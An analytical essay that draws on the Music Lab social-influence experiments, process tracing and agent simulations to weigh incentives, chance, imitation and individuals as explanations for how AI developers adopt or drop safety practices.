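In 2004 and 2005, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a small market in which history could run several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes their website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for teenagers and young adults.

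The researchers ran two experiments. In each, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, whose members saw only the names of bands and songs, and divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world could also see how many times earlier visitors there had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, and none could influence another. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the worlds listed them by popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

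In these experiments, a song's popularity was self-reinforcing. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that a participant in the first experiment had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was currently most popular, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

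The songs' rankings then diverged between worlds. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another, as Watts recalled in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The differences between worlds were about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance.

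A song's appeal still affected its success. The researchers measured appeal by the song's share of downloads in the independent group, where listeners could not see what others had downloaded. Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but that almost any other result was possible. Averaged over all eight worlds, success followed appeal closely. An observer who saw only one world could not have computed that average or known which hits were lucky.

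Later work somewhat weakens the case for chance. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues applied a test devised by Arnout van de Rijt to the original data and found that 15 of the 16 worlds corrected themselves over time. In the worlds with random order, the correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half of the experiment to 0.77 in the second. Page layout may also explain part of the divergence. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman found that a song or story's position in a list had twice the effect of social influence, and another team that repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory found no social influence.

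### From songs to companies

The Music Lab experiment showed that similar people starting from identical conditions can produce different winners when they see each other's choices. The winner looks inevitable afterwards because people agree more when they see more of each other's choices, and agreement looks like evidence of quality. Twelve similar safety frameworks could give the same impression.

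How far this applies to companies depends on how they choose. Teenagers could download songs for free, whereas a board that adopts a precaution may lose money and can consult lawyers first. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, people listened to about twice as many songs, and the results varied less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that listening to more songs kept good ones from going unnoticed. By analogy, a developer that reviewed many possible safeguards would depend less on which ones happened to be popular.

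*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) found that other people's choices affected which songs participants sampled but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If boards behave similarly, imitation would help determine which practices they consider, and costs and benefits would determine which ones they approve.

Other differences could make chance more important among companies than among listeners. A song sounds the same however many people download it, but a developer loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too. Each world also had about 700 participants, so one listener with unusual taste hardly mattered after the first few dozen. With only five developers, each one chooses early enough that an unusual decision could affect what the others do.

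### Tracing a decision through documents and testimony

Since nobody can rerun the industry, investigators have to look inside individual decisions. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence by what it does to an explanation:

- A *hoop* test is one that an explanation must pass to survive, though passing proves little.
- A *smoking gun* confirms an explanation, but its absence weakens the explanation only somewhat.
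- A *straw in the wind* shifts the odds slightly.
- A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Such evidence is rare.

The claim that a company dropped a precaution because of its cost can be true only if the executives knew about the cost beforehand, so checking whether they knew is a hoop test. The claim passes this test for Anthropic's policy change, because by Karnofsky's account the company's leaders foresaw a pause that might last years. A board paper recommending the change to protect revenue would be a smoking gun.

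Invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose an investigator thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and expects to find such a board paper 20% of the time if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. Finding the paper raises the claim's probability to 95%, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 45%. Now suppose the executives would have known the cost 95% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Proof that they knew raises the probability from 50% to 70%, and proof that they did not know lowers it to 8%.

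An investigator who favours incentives should therefore look for evidence against that view, such as records of executives who decided before anyone had estimated the cost, or who kept a precaution that their own staff expected to lose money. One who favours chance should look for drafts that kept reaching the same conclusion regardless of which director was absent or which meeting was delayed.

To explain a safety practice by imitation, an investigator first has to show that there was a norm to imitate. Collier's example is Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in crises after 1945. Before she could attribute this to a "nuclear taboo", she had to show that the 1945 bombings had horrified people, how widespread the horror was, and that it amounted to a taboo. A developer's claim to have followed industry practice needs the same kind of evidence, and a draft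 older than the practice it supposedly copied would count against the claim.

Also, proving one cause does not always rule out another. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorses Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations can both be true. For example, a board paper about revenue would not show that the chief executive's convictions were irrelevant.

### Shocks, movers and simulations

A new law or a notorious accident can affect several companies on the same day, so an investigator can compare their responses. Lasting differences between equally exposed companies would be evidence against incentives as the explanation. If the companies soon acted alike despite different leaders and histories, that would be evidence against chance, early choices and the influence of particular people.

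With five companies, even a perfect match between incentives and behavior is weak evidence that the incentives caused the behavior. Suppose a law covers three of the companies, and exactly those three tighten their testing. There are ten ways to choose three companies from five, so if three were going to tighten their testing anyway, there is a one in ten chance that they would be the three the law covers. The companies are also rarely equally exposed. For example, OpenAI's incidents in 2026 were worse than Anthropic's.

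Staff who move between companies offer another comparison, as they did in the studies of managers. If a practice continues at the old company and never appears at the new one, the person who moved probably didn't cause it. The reason for the move matters a lot. Leike's move to Anthropic reveals little about his influence there, because Anthropic already wanted the research it hired him to lead. Someone who left because of illness or a partner's job would be a better test, but few senior safety researchers leave for such reasons in any one year.

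Simulations can supply the missing reruns if the simulated actors behave like real ones. Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 168,480 AI agents, using 13 language models and 17 worlds per model. The agents read the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs and chose which to recommend. When agents could see earlier recommendations in a list sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did, for all 13 models.

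However, the amount of herding depended heavily on the model. In the sorted lists, GPT-5 departed from its independent judgement about as much as people had, and the small model Gemma 3 4B more than eight times as much. More capable models generally herded less. A simulation of five AI developers would have the same weakness, because its estimate of *p* would partly depend on which model played the executives. It would be more useful for checking whether a conclusion holds under different assumptions. If a practice won in nearly every run, regardless of which model the researchers used and how strongly the simulated firms responded to profit, someone who favoured chance as the explanation should reconsider.

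### Explanations after the fact

Hindsight makes all these methods harder to use. In a book excerpted in Cornell Alumni Magazine, Watts recalls how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld presented a study of American soldiers. The study found that city men had been happier in the wartime army than rural men, which seems obvious because city men were used to crowds and chains of command. But Lazarsfeld deliberately told readers the opposite first, and that seems obvious too, because rural men were used to hardship.

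If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI had refused them, commentators could have explained that outcome just as easily, by pointing out that Anthropic already worked on classified networks and had the most to lose, and that OpenAI had a nonprofit's mission to protect.

Watts also thinks people habitually overestimate how much individuals drive social change. Founders have extra reasons to do so, because a reputation for foresight helps them recruit and raise money. Interviewers mostly meet founders who succeeded. If 32 founders each take five gambles at even odds, on average one will win all five without any skill, and interviewers will probably ask that founder to explain the success.

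Statements made before the outcome was known partly solve this problem. Anthropic's 2023 statement that it hoped for a "race to the top" is better evidence of its aims at the time than anything its founders say now about that year. Stories about luck also need to be checked against statements from the time, because people like to retell narrow escapes whether or not they changed anything.

### What each account predicts

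Investigators can also avoid hindsight bias by writing down their predictions before events happen. The table gives each account's predictions for four kinds of event that are likely to happen again.

| Account | A new developer enters | A safety leader leaves | A rival drops a practice | A new law takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Soon acts like firms with similar customers and investors | Little changes | Others follow if the practice is costly | Covered firms change together, as far as the penalties reach |
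| Chance in small groups | Its customers are a poor guide to its practices | Effects vary widely between similar firms | Sometimes others follow, sometimes not | Similar firms differ wherever the law leaves room |
| Early choices | Keeps what its founders chose, even where older firms differ | The practice continues | Others keep theirs | Firms fit the law into their existing routines |
| Imitation | Copies the most respected firm | Little changes, unless other firms copy that one | Others follow even if the practice is cheap | Firms outside the law adopt its rules too |
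| Particular people | Depends on whom it hires | The practice weakens there and appears at the leader's next firm | Firms whose leaders believe in it keep it | Committed leaders exceed the law, others do the minimum |

When one company drops a safety practice, its rivals' response is especially useful for telling imitation from incentives if the practice takes little money or effort. Both explanations predict that rivals will abandon a demanding practice. Rost notes that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market rewards others for doing the same. Google DeepMind's looser terms for a pause, two months after Anthropic withdrew its own promise, therefore fit both explanations. Only imitation predicts that companies will also drop a practice that takes almost no money or effort. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* describes how organisations that want to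 look up to date adopt practices that are gaining popularity and abandon those that are losing it.

After a new law, investigators should check what companies do as well as what they publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Jonas Schuett's warning that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. An investigator who reads only the published policies might therefore mistake five new policies for five changes in conduct.

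The predictions for chance are the vaguest, so people tend to attribute to chance whatever the other accounts fail to explain. But that remainder also includes the effects of every incentive nobody measured, such as a private warning from an insurer. Showing that chance mattered requires identifying the accident and explaining how it changed the decision.

### What follows for action

If chance matters a great deal, a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 website comments, in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave some comments a single up-vote or down-vote when they first appeared. Comments given an up-vote attracted more up-votes from later readers. Those given a down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel the effect.

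Larger interventions can work too. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts showed some of them the Music Lab songs with the popularity rankings inverted. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

The same sensitivity makes the results hard to predict. Suppose a foundation funds ten early projects, such as a shared format for test results or a visiting post for an outside evaluator, and each has a 10% chance of setting a norm. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, but nobody can predict which one. If each project is equally likely to provoke a backlash that does as much harm as a success does good, the expected benefit is zero. Early projects make most sense when people know which direction is better and can easily reverse a mistake.

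It may also be possible to make imitation more reliable. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) finds that a market like Music Lab becomes predictable if the site lists songs by quality instead of popularity, because people then converge on the best ones. An evaluator could rank safeguards by how well they withstand attack, so that developers copy the strongest one instead of the most common. This requires a good measure of quality, which is much harder to get for safeguards than for songs.

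If incentives dominate, a push of this kind will not last, because a company that an enthusiast persuades to adopt an expensive precaution will drop it when it has to pay. Changing the payoffs through liability, insurance, government purchasing or law is more reliable, because it does not depend on who attends a meeting. It can also help if chance matters, because a large enough change in payoffs stops luck from affecting the outcome. In the two-strategy version of the race experiment, only careful play was stable once the risk was high enough.

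Someone who is unsure which view is right can pursue more than one course. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $1 million pilot project has a 20% chance of establishing a practice if chance matters and a 1% chance if incentives dominate. A $15 million campaign for a liability law has a 30% chance in either case, or two percentage points per million dollars. The pilot offers a better return for anyone who thinks it at least 6% likely that chance matters. But if incentives dominate, the pilot will almost certainly fail, and only the campaign has a reasonable chance. The pilot's odds would also fall once companies had settled into another practice. The law could still work years later, though it might need heavier penalties by then.
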